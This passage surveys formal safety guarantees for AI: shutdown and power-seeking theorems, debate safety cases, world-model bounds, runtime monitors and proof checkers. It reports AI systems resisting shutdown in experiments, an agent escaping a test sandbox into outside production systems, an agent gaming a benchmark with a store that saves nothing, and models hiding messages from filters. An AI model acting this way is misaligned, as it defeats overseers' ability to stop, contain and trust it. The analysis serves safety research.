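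The scoring error in this bound is the largest error in any possible situation. Nayebi's abstract describes it as a mean-squared error, which is much easier to measure but gives a weaker guarantee. If the score is wrong by 10 in one situation in a million and correct otherwise, the mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but the largest error is still 10. Maximising the score can lead a system to that one situation.

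The guarantee weakens further when the system makes a series of decisions. Nayebi's theorem discounts future rewards, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. In the appendix, Nayebi finds that the theorem's conditions can all hold only if γ is below 1/3 at best, and suggests capping rewards otherwise. In fact, γ must be below 1/9. One condition requires α₄ to be greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total that includes the four largest weights, and this total is more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of those four.

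A system with γ = 0.1 hardly plans ahead, because a reward three steps away counts for a thousandth of its value. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of steps. With γ = 0.1 and ten steps, it multiplies the errors by more than a billion, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing unless the learned scores are nearly perfect.

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible system need not be beneficial. If the human approves everything, an obedient system will carry out harmful actions. And if an attacker may have altered the system, no general test can decide whether it will ever misbehave, because such a test would solve the halting problem: no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops.

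### Why most goals favour staying on

The power-seeking theorems concern systems not designed to be corrigible. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) considers an agent in an environment with finitely many states. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. In this paper, an action seeks power if it leads to states from which the agent could do well on a wider range of reward functions.

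The argument works by counting the ways to assign rewards to outcomes. Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways: a ghost catches the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Being caught gets the 10 in two of them, so surviving is best in the other four. If being caught were one of 100 possible outcomes, each with a different reward, it would be best in 1% of the assignments.

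Turner and colleagues proved a general theorem about agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Suppose the long-run outcomes available after a first action include a copy of those available after a second. Then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can never leave, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

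"Most" here refers to the number of rearrangements, not to how likely anyone is to use them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorem also covers only optimal policies, and even AI systems that outperform people are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

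Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* from outcome A to outcome B if a certain rearrangement turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If every setting that favours A has n different rearrangements that favour B, and no two settings share one, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

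This condition is very weak. A program that ignores rewards and picks one of the three Pac-Man endings at random meets it, and survives two-thirds of the time. The tendency the theorem describes therefore does not require anything like a desire for power. The condition excludes a program that always chooses the ghost.

A system must also be capable enough that changing its settings changes the outcome. In Turner and Tadepalli's example, the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning algorithm called DQN could not find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. Algorithms that explore better can learn to leave when the rewards favour leaving. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce systems that seek power.

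### Do the theorems apply to trained systems?

Applying these theorems to trained systems also requires assuming that changing the training rewards changes the system's goals in a corresponding way. Turner and Tadepalli call this speculation. They also cite an essay from the same year in which Turner argues that capable systems trained with rewards are not necessarily best understood as trying to maximise reward. Rewards change the network during training, but this does not ensure that the finished system will pursue reward in new situations. Turner had thus questioned a step that many readers would need to get from the 2019 theorem to a prediction about real systems.

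Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to fill this gap in 2023. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that gives the best behaviour in the training situations. They then considered a new situation in which the agent can shut down or carry on. For any reward function that favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent gives enough weight to future rewards, the new reward function favours carrying on. It fits the training data equally well, so the agent is at least as likely to avoid shutdown as to accept it. Adding more states of this kind makes shutdown even less likely.

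In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. That assumption implies that an AI system that has learned not to steal garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Real systems learn general features, such as what theft is, and use them in new cases. This is a convincing objection to treating the count as a probability, but it doesn't show that training will produce systems that accept shutdown, because a system can learn the wrong lesson and apply it consistently to new cases.

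Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Thornley proved from six assumptions that an agent that prefers what would happen if its shutdown button stayed unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, while an agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. One assumption is that the agent cares about tampering with the button only for its results. Thorstad replies that an agent that respects human wishes would care about the tampering itself once someone had asked it to shut down. He adds that the request would also be evidence to the agent that carrying on might be dangerous. The off-switch game rests on the same reasoning as this second reply, so Carey's sign error is a counterexample to the reply too.

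Experiments don't show that AI systems generally resist shutdown, or that they can be relied on to accept it. In a test by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, thirteen AI systems were solving maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three systems by explaining more clearly how to comply. Wording made a large difference in these tests, and none of the theorems predicts how a system will interpret an instruction.

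The dispute matters in practice because some proposed remedies reduce performance. Thornley and others have trained simple agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by delaying shutdown. Thorstad describes a game that lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button. Five steps are enough to collect both coins, but an agent with no preference between the lengths chooses one at random. The potential loss has no upper limit, because the longer game could contain any number of coins.

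### Debate between ideal players

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that people can't answer without help. Two AI systems give competing answers and criticise each other's arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 numbers and the judge has time to look at only one. The debater who claims a total must also state the total of each half. If the claimed total is wrong, at least one of the half totals must be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After ten rounds of this, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can check.

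In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei showed that, with optimal debaters, a judge who can only do polynomial-time checks can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that if the debaters can also cross-examine each other, the result extends to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

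These results depend on ideal players. In the example, the honest debater has to know which half is wrong, and for harder questions finding out could take exponentially many steps. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with protocols in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

A difficulty called the *obfuscated arguments problem* remained. A dishonest debater may be able to give a long argument containing an error that neither debater can feasibly find. The honest debater then knows the conclusion is false but can't point to the false step.

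The same three researchers proposed *prover–estimator debate* in 2025 to deal with this. The prover breaks a conclusion into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The rewards are meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy. The estimator should need at most a polynomial factor more computation than the prover.

The theorem requires *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer. An argument that needs 100 independent claims all to be true is unstable. If each claim is 99% likely, the conclusion is about 37% likely. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely. An estimator would have to tell 99% from 99.9% reliably to get the right answer. According to Buhl and colleagues, the protocol gives no answer to unstable questions, so instability makes it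 less useful rather than unsafe. Nobody knows how many important questions are stable.

### The debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, examined what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They sketched a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI that does research inside an AI company. It works in a datacentre with no outside connection, sends back a research paper, and is then reset. The developer trains it through debate and keeps training it while it is in use.

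The argument has four main claims:

| Claim | What a proof or calculation could show | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | Such an equilibrium exists for debaters with realistic computing power | Training finds it |
| At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a much longer process that examines every argument | That process is reliable, its human judges have no serious biases, and the questions are stable |
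| The error rate stays below ε during use | Continued training limits the total loss, if the training signal is good | Updates come often enough and reach every copy of the system |
| The system can't cause unacceptable harm at error rate ε | The expected number of errors is less than the number needed to cause harm | Experts have correctly estimated how many errors that would take |

At a global equilibrium, neither debater could do better by switching to any other policy. The debate theorem covers only debaters that play nearly as well as possible, so a developer must also show that training has produced such debaters. This restriction is the main difference between debate theorems and most security proofs in cryptography, which cover every efficient attacker, including one that plays badly.

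That is the weakest part of the case. The policy may have stopped improving because training has found the best one, or because it has settled on a worse one that small changes cannot improve. A capable system might also fail to try certain strategies during training, so training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees" to rule this out, but say that nobody yet knows how to obtain them. In their diagram, they left blank the spaces for evidence that exploration is the main obstacle to reaching the equilibrium and for evidence of stability.

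The evidence that training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time is also weak. A polynomial-time method exists for a related kind of game that is small enough to write out as a table, but debate between large neural networks is not such a game. Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques can't support a strong safety argument. Their sketch is still useful because it shows which missing results would matter most. A better debate protocol alone could not supply the missing evidence about training.

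### When errors are not random

The last claim in the safety case is a conclusion about harm drawn from an error rate, and it depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions before each reset and is wrong 0.1% of the time, or ten times on average, and that sabotaging the research would take ten particular wrong actions. If errors were independent and random, the chance of getting all ten of those actions wrong would be 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. A system that chose when to be wrong could get all ten wrong before every reset without exceeding its 0.1% error rate.

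Buhl and colleagues therefore assume that every error is the worst one possible. The developer must show that the system can't make enough errors between resets to cause unacceptable harm. In the example, an error rate of 0.1% would be too high. The resets must also prevent the system from coordinating across periods, since otherwise it could spread the sabotage over several of them.

Repeated checking has a similar weakness. The sketch requires each research paper to pass several debates before anyone uses it. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a serious flaw, all five debates in a series would miss it in only one of every 100,000 flawed papers. But if all five relied on judges with the same blind spot, a paper that exploited it would pass them all. Judges' random mistakes should also average out during training, but shared biases would not.

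Errors in the training signal also add up over time. With a perfect signal, the total loss over T decisions grows no faster than √T, apart from constant factors. If the signal allows an error rate of ε′, the bound gains a term proportional to ε′T. For a million decisions and an error rate of 1%, √T is 1,000 and ε′T is 10,000, so the term from errors the signal misses soon dominates the bound.

None of this helps when a single wrong action could be catastrophic, because the system could make that action its one error. Buhl and colleagues limit their sketch to settings where harm requires many errors. They hope to extend it by having the system generate many possible actions and checking them before it takes any of them, but they do not expect this to fully solve the problem.

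## What a soundness theorem for AI safety would have to state

Some published results in reinforcement learning, robotics and complexity theory extend a guarantee from a model to a real system without assuming, as the debate theorems do, that an AI system reasons almost perfectly. Each contains part of what a soundness theorem for AI safety would need.

### The simulation lemma

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. If it plans with a learned world model, its developers need to know how much errors in that model can affect its performance. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh addressed this in 2002 with the *simulation lemma*, which bounds how differently one policy can perform in two similar environments.

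Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a sharper version. One step of their proof also gives a bound on the probability of failure, which is what a safety guarantee needs. Suppose that in every state, whatever the AI system does, the world model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability of what happens next. Then:

1. One can run the world model and reality side by side so that they move to the same state with probability at least 1 − δ.
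2. They still agree after H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ.
3. As long as they agree, either both have failed or neither has.

The two probabilities of failure therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ, which is never more than Hδ. If H is 10,000 steps and δ is one in a million, Hδ is 0.01. If a verifier then proves that the AI system fails with probability at most 0.001 in the world model, the real probability of failure is at most 0.011. Dalrymple and colleagues used similar reasoning to calculate how world-model error weakens their certificates.

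No general theorem can do better than this. If a machine stays safe forever in the world model but the real machine breaks with probability δ at each step, the real probability of failure after H steps is exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ. Lobel and Parr use a similar pair of environments to prove that their bound on rewards is also the best possible.

The original bound on the error in predicted reward was much looser, because it assumed the world model could misplace another δ of the probability at every step, even after all the probability had been misplaced. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and a reward loses 1% of its value for each step of delay, so the total is at most 100. If δ is 0.01, the original lemma allows the predicted total to be wrong by up to 99, while Lobel and Parr's version allows an error of about 50.

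### Why average accuracy is not enough

The lemma requires the limit δ to hold in every state the AI system can reach. Developers usually measure a world model's error on past data, which covers only states already visited. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma for this situation, with an extra term in the bound for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

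Suppose the operators of a chemical plant open a certain valve once in a million steps, and the world model is completely wrong about what happens when they do. Its average error on their records is only about one in a million. But an AI system that opens the valve at its first step encounters the full error then. If the world model wrongly predicts that opening the valve saves money, a system that searches for savings will open it.

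A limit that holds everywhere does not have this weakness, because it applies to every policy, including whichever one the search selects. Lobel and Parr also show that a policy planned in the world model falls short of the best policy in reality by at most twice the error bound.

Such a limit is hard to obtain from data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that the simulation bound is already tight, so further improvement has to come from how developers train the simulator. It proposes a minimax objective, which trains the simulator against the worst case instead of the average.

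### Monitors that check the model

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, take a different approach and check whether reality fits the model while the system runs. Their method is for computers that control physical machinery. One of their examples is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller measures the water level x, chooses a rate of inflow, and runs again within ε seconds. If the tank holds at most m litres, the model permits an inflow of at most

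(m − x)/ε.

If a 100-litre tank contains 99 litres and its controller runs at least every two seconds, the inflow limit is 0.5 litres per second, so at most one litre enters before the controller runs again. A proof in differential dynamic logic, which describes programs that interact with continuous physical change, covers every starting level and any number of repetitions.

The proof assumes that the level changes exactly as the chosen flow predicts. As *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out, it covers the real tank only to the extent that the model is adequate. ModelPlex therefore generates two checks from the model, with proofs that they are the right ones:

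- The controller monitor checks that the chosen action is one the model permits.
- The plant monitor checks that the model can explain the change in the sensor readings.

As long as both checks succeed, the safety proof applies to the run so far. If rain makes the tank fill too fast, the plant monitor raises an alarm.

An alarm from the controller monitor is easier to handle than one from the plant monitor. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) proves that a safe fallback can recover from a bad control decision, because the system can discard the decision before it reaches the machinery. The plant monitor detects a problem only after it has happened, so Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee a safe fallback only if the real system stays close enough to the model. They need a similar limit on what happens between sensor readings. If no such limit is known,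 the monitors can still trigger an early response, but nobody can prove that it will be enough.

Other researchers have applied the method to AI systems that learn. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses ModelPlex to detect when a system departs from the model's assumptions, and proposes a way to update the model, the control software and the safety proof together.

Monitoring also has limits that better proofs do not remove. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that not every verified property can be monitored, and that a monitor relies on the step that turns physical events into symbols. For example, a car's monitor might check the distance to the nearest pedestrian, as estimated by a neural network from camera images. If the network misses the pedestrian, the monitor may detect no departure from the model.

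### Comparing a controller with its model in advance

Engineers can also compare a controller with its model before deployment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a proof to do this for RSS, the set of driving rules for self-driving cars. It first verifies a *control envelope*, which permits a range of safe actions in each situation, and then constructs a controller that always chooses an action from that range. The controller is therefore a refinement of the envelope and inherits its safety proof.

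A refinement proof requires a controller that people can analyse. For a large neural network, they may have to rely instead on conformance testing, in which they give the controller and the model the same inputs and check that the outputs agree closely enough. The result covers only the inputs they tried. A network with a hidden trigger, such as the one Zombori and colleagues designed, could pass every test that does not include the trigger.

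### Checkers that no AI system can fool

Some guarantees need no assumption about the AI system at all. Suppose someone asks an AI system for the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. It answers 18 and also supplies the numbers 4 and −5. A short program can check that 18 divides both 252 and 198, and that

4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18.

Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 18. The check is equally reliable whether the answer came from an expert or from an AI system trying to deceive its user.

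*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for *interactive proofs*, in which the checker may also ask the prover random questions. The checker has *soundness error* s if, for every question and every wrong answer, no prover can make it accept that answer with probability above s. The prover may know the checker's code and have unlimited computing power.

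A separate number, β, is the probability that the AI system answers a typical question and then convinces the checker. At least a fraction β − s of its answers must be correct, which is 94.9% if β is 0.95 and s is 0.001. This average gives no assurance about any one answer, but for any question, however unusual, the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most 0.001.

Amit and colleagues prove that one of their training methods works, but only under simplifying mathematical conditions that may not hold in practice. If training goes badly, β is low and the system is less useful, but the checker is no more likely to accept a wrong answer.

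Very small soundness errors are achievable. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes six families of test problems for AI agents in which the checker accepts a false claim with probability below 2⁻²³ (about one in eight million).

These figures apply only when the checker is a correctly implemented algorithm with a proof of soundness. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that when language models did the checking on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, their verdicts were little better than chance. People also make mistakes when they check, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much of the research on verifying AI outputs assumes the checker makes none.

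For each kind of task, someone must also define exactly what counts as a correct answer and write a checker. Interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Whether a business plan will harm people becomes such a problem only once someone has expressed it mathematically, which is usually the difficult part.

### The outline of a theorem

These results and cryptography's soundness theorems suggest what a full theorem for AI safety would look like. The outline below is an inference from them, not a published theorem.

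*If* an AI system breaks its specification with probability at most p over H steps in the world model, *and*

- the world model misplaces at most δ of the probability per step, wherever the system can go,
- the specification has the same meaning in reality as in the world model, and
- the hardware and code carry out the verified policy, except with probability η over the whole run,

*then* the real system breaks the specification with probability at most

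p + Hδ + η.

If p is 0.001, H is 10,000, δ is one in a million and η is 0.0001, the total is 0.0111. About 90% of that comes from error in the world model, so a better verifier or more reliable hardware would reduce the total only slightly. For a system with several parts, the theorem would also have to state how their guarantees combine.

This gives five requirements, each with a counterpart in cryptography:

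| Requirement | Counterpart in cryptography | Published candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted behaviours that cover everything the AI system can do | The mapping lemma | ModelPlex, for one monitored run at a time |
| A bound on error that survives optimisation | Security against every efficient attacker | The simulation lemma, if δ holds everywhere; Murray's theorem, for rounding |
| A specification whose meaning carries over | The condition that matches acceptable symbolic and concrete traces | Only for narrow, measurable properties |
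| Composition | Universal composability | A theorem about an AI system with a filter |
| An account of hardware and code | Verified compilers and leakage models | A verified chain from a robot's model to machine code |

### Behaviours outside the model

Recent incidents show how far AI agents are from having anything like the mapping lemma. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes two. In July 2026, an OpenAI system taking a cybersecurity test escaped its test environment and broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. In three of the 141,006 test runs covered by a separate review, Claude reached the real systems of outside organisations through a badly configured environment.

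In both cases the evaluators had assumed that the test environment was isolated. In a world model with that assumption, the probability of reaching an outside system is zero, so verification within the model could not have revealed the danger. The Claude review found that about one run in 47,000 did reach an outside system. A ModelPlex-style monitor could have blocked any connection that the world model did not permit, but only if it covered every route out of the test environment.

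Krentsel and colleagues also describe an error that optimisation made worse. An AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves values and returns them on request. Its version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not save the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could regenerate them when asked. An ordinary programmer would probably never have written such a program, so the difference between the benchmark and real use might have done no harm. But the agent was searching for speed, and exploiting that difference offered the largest gain.

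### Specifications that keep their meaning

Some physical specifications carry over from the model to reality almost as easily as mutual authentication does under the mapping lemma. For example, "the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle is never negative" means much the same in the world model and in reality if the sensors detect every obstacle.

Most of what people want from AI systems is harder to express. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) separates the soundness of a verifier from the fidelity of the specification it checks. It cites a 1997 argument by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson that meeting a specification satisfies a requirement only when combined with knowledge about the world. A manager's approval of a specification records a decision but doesn't prove that the specification captures the requirement.

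Tan applied this distinction to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. A design program written by an AI system passed all 23 automatic checks, and the calculated stresses were favourable. Tan's procedure still referred the stress criteria to an engineer instead of passing them, because there was too little evidence that the calculations were accurate enough. This approach is careful, but it relies on human judgement where a soundness theorem would have a proof.

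Another difficulty concerns specifications that compare two runs. For example, a safety specification might require an AI system to behave the same whether or not people are watching. As with secrecy, a refinement proof alone would not preserve this property.

### Combining several AI systems

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) offers a candidate composition theorem. It covers a "creative" AI system, which proposes an answer, combined with a "boring" one, which accepts or rejects it. The creative system might be responsible for helpfulness and the boring one for harmlessness. A system is "complete" if it usually meets its goal when nobody is attacking it. Under the theorem, if each system is complete and secure for its own goal, the combination is complete and secure for both.

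Cryptographers rely on this kind of modular result, but most of the difficulty is in its assumptions. Someone must first show that the boring system is secure, and Villa and colleagues expect it to be about as complex as the creative one. When the boring system rejects a proposal, the combined system returns an empty answer, so whether the combination is complete depends on whether an empty answer counts as acceptable.

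### From the model to machine code

The fifth requirement has the most developed candidate. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends ModelPlex from a mathematical model to the program that runs on a robot. The robot must not hit obstacles. Its top speed is V and its controller runs at least every ε seconds, so it can travel at most εV before the next decision. The monitor lets it move only if the nearest obstacle is at least that far away. With a top speed of 0.5 metres per second and a decision every 0.2 seconds, that distance is 10 centimetres.

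An unverified program, which could be a neural network, chooses the speed. A verified program around it, called a sandbox, checks each choice and stops the robot if the choice fails. To account for rounding, the sandbox replaces each real number with an interval certain to contain it. Rounding can leave the result of a check uncertain, but the sandbox can always stop the robot. A verified compiler turns the sandbox into machine code, and proofs connect each stage to the next. Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on ordinary robot hardware.

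Users must still trust the cores of two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines of code in total), a small parser and the arithmetic solvers. They must also assume that the unverified controller cannot alter the sandbox's memory. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary control software but much less safe for an AI system that can find and exploit unknown flaws, as the system that reached Hugging Face did.

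### The objection that the gaps never close

Krentsel and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully establish the conditions of such a theorem. A sound proof closes what they call the *evaluation gap*, the possibility that a program passes its checks but violates the stated requirements within the model. But they argue that, in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that the model gap and the requirement gap are closed.

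On the model gap, they argue that reasoning within a model cannot reveal what the model omits. Adding detail produces a larger model with the same problem. Real-world testing avoids this, but many important conditions, such as a large power cut, are too rare, costly or dangerous to test. The world also changes after the test, sometimes because of the new system.

The requirement gap is difficult because people can often judge a particular result more easily than they can state the general rule. For example, few would think to specify that a database must store the values it receives. People may also discover what they want only after seeing the system at work. A program trained on their past judgements might match all of them and still be wrong about a new case.

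Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions when the environment and the goal are both strictly limited. An eight-bit adder has 65,536 possible input pairs, and its specification is (x + y) mod 256. Both gaps can be closed for that property, but doing so does not automatically close them for the adder's timing, power consumption or behaviour when it overheats.

For most software, they recommend treating code written by AI agents as possibly compromised and releasing it in stages. A monitor should watch each important assumption, and people should revise the requirements or the model when something goes wrong. They acknowledge that monitors built from the same documents as the program may share its omissions.

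This objection is convincing against any claim of an unconditional guarantee, but soundness theorems are still useful. Cryptographers have never certified that their models are complete either, as the SSH packet counters showed. A soundness theorem lists the conditions that matter and can show how much each one contributes to the risk, which engineers need to know to decide what to monitor. The theorem therefore complements the monitoring that Krentsel and colleagues recommend, and ModelPlex already combines the two.

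### The case for cryptographic definitions

Villa and colleagues are more hopeful about formal methods. They point out that early cryptographers considered a scheme secure until somebody broke it. Formal definitions and reductions later gave the field a way to measure security and to build complex protocols from trusted components. Villa and colleagues think the security of AI agents is at a similar stage, with many proposed defences and no common basis for comparing them.

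The framework describes an AI system as a set of algorithms for learning from data and answering prompts. A rule φ determines whether an answer is acceptable for a given prompt and context. Each version of the security game specifies whether the attacker can see the network's internals, alter its training data or insert material into the context. The attacker wins by getting the system to produce an unacceptable answer.

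AI systems make mistakes even when nobody attacks them, so we define the attacker's advantage as the failure rate under attack minus the normal failure rate. If a system gives unacceptable answers 2% of the time in ordinary use and an attacker can raise this to 30%, the advantage is 0.28.

The framework's precise definitions have already exposed a conflict between privacy and learning that would otherwise have been easy to miss. One strict definition of privacy requires that nobody can tell which of two items was in the training data, even if they know all the other data. Villa and colleagues prove that a classifier with this property could not learn to distinguish cats from dogs. They conclude that developers should identify the data that needs protection instead of treating all of it as confidential.

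The main weakness is φ. In a cryptographic game, a program can usually tell whether the attacker has won, for example by comparing a guess with a secret bit. Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement φ, because no algorithm can decide whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless in every context. The game still defines "secure" precisely relative to φ, but nobody can run it automatically to measure a real system, and a reduction cannot include a step that checks whether the attacker has succeeded. The approach is more promising for narrow goals that a program can check, such as never sending a file to an unapproved address.

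### Where the comparison with cryptography breaks down

Cryptographers can change their components to fit the abstraction, as Backes and colleagues did with their library. Developers cannot do this with a large neural network, because they train it instead of assembling it from parts with known properties, but they can design what surrounds it. With both VeriPhy's sandbox and the checkers of Amit and colleagues, the guarantee rests on a small component that people wrote, and the AI system remains unverified.

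A deeper difference is that cryptographers can treat an attack as infeasible when a reduction shows that it could be used to solve a well-studied hard problem. An AI system's misuse of a bank account would not solve such a problem, so AI safety has no general method for showing that behaviour outside the model is extremely unlikely. Physical limits can sometimes replace a hardness assumption, as with the distance a robot can travel in a fifth of a second. Some interactive proofs need no hardness assumption, because they are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

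Hard problems can also make an AI system more difficult to keep safe. Ball and other researchers showed in 2025 that an AI system can hide a harmful message in output that a filter cannot distinguish from harmless text, assuming there is a problem that is too hard for the filter but not for the reader. Villa and colleagues reply that such a system would not be complete by their definition. But completeness depends on φ, so no program can check whether a particular system is complete.
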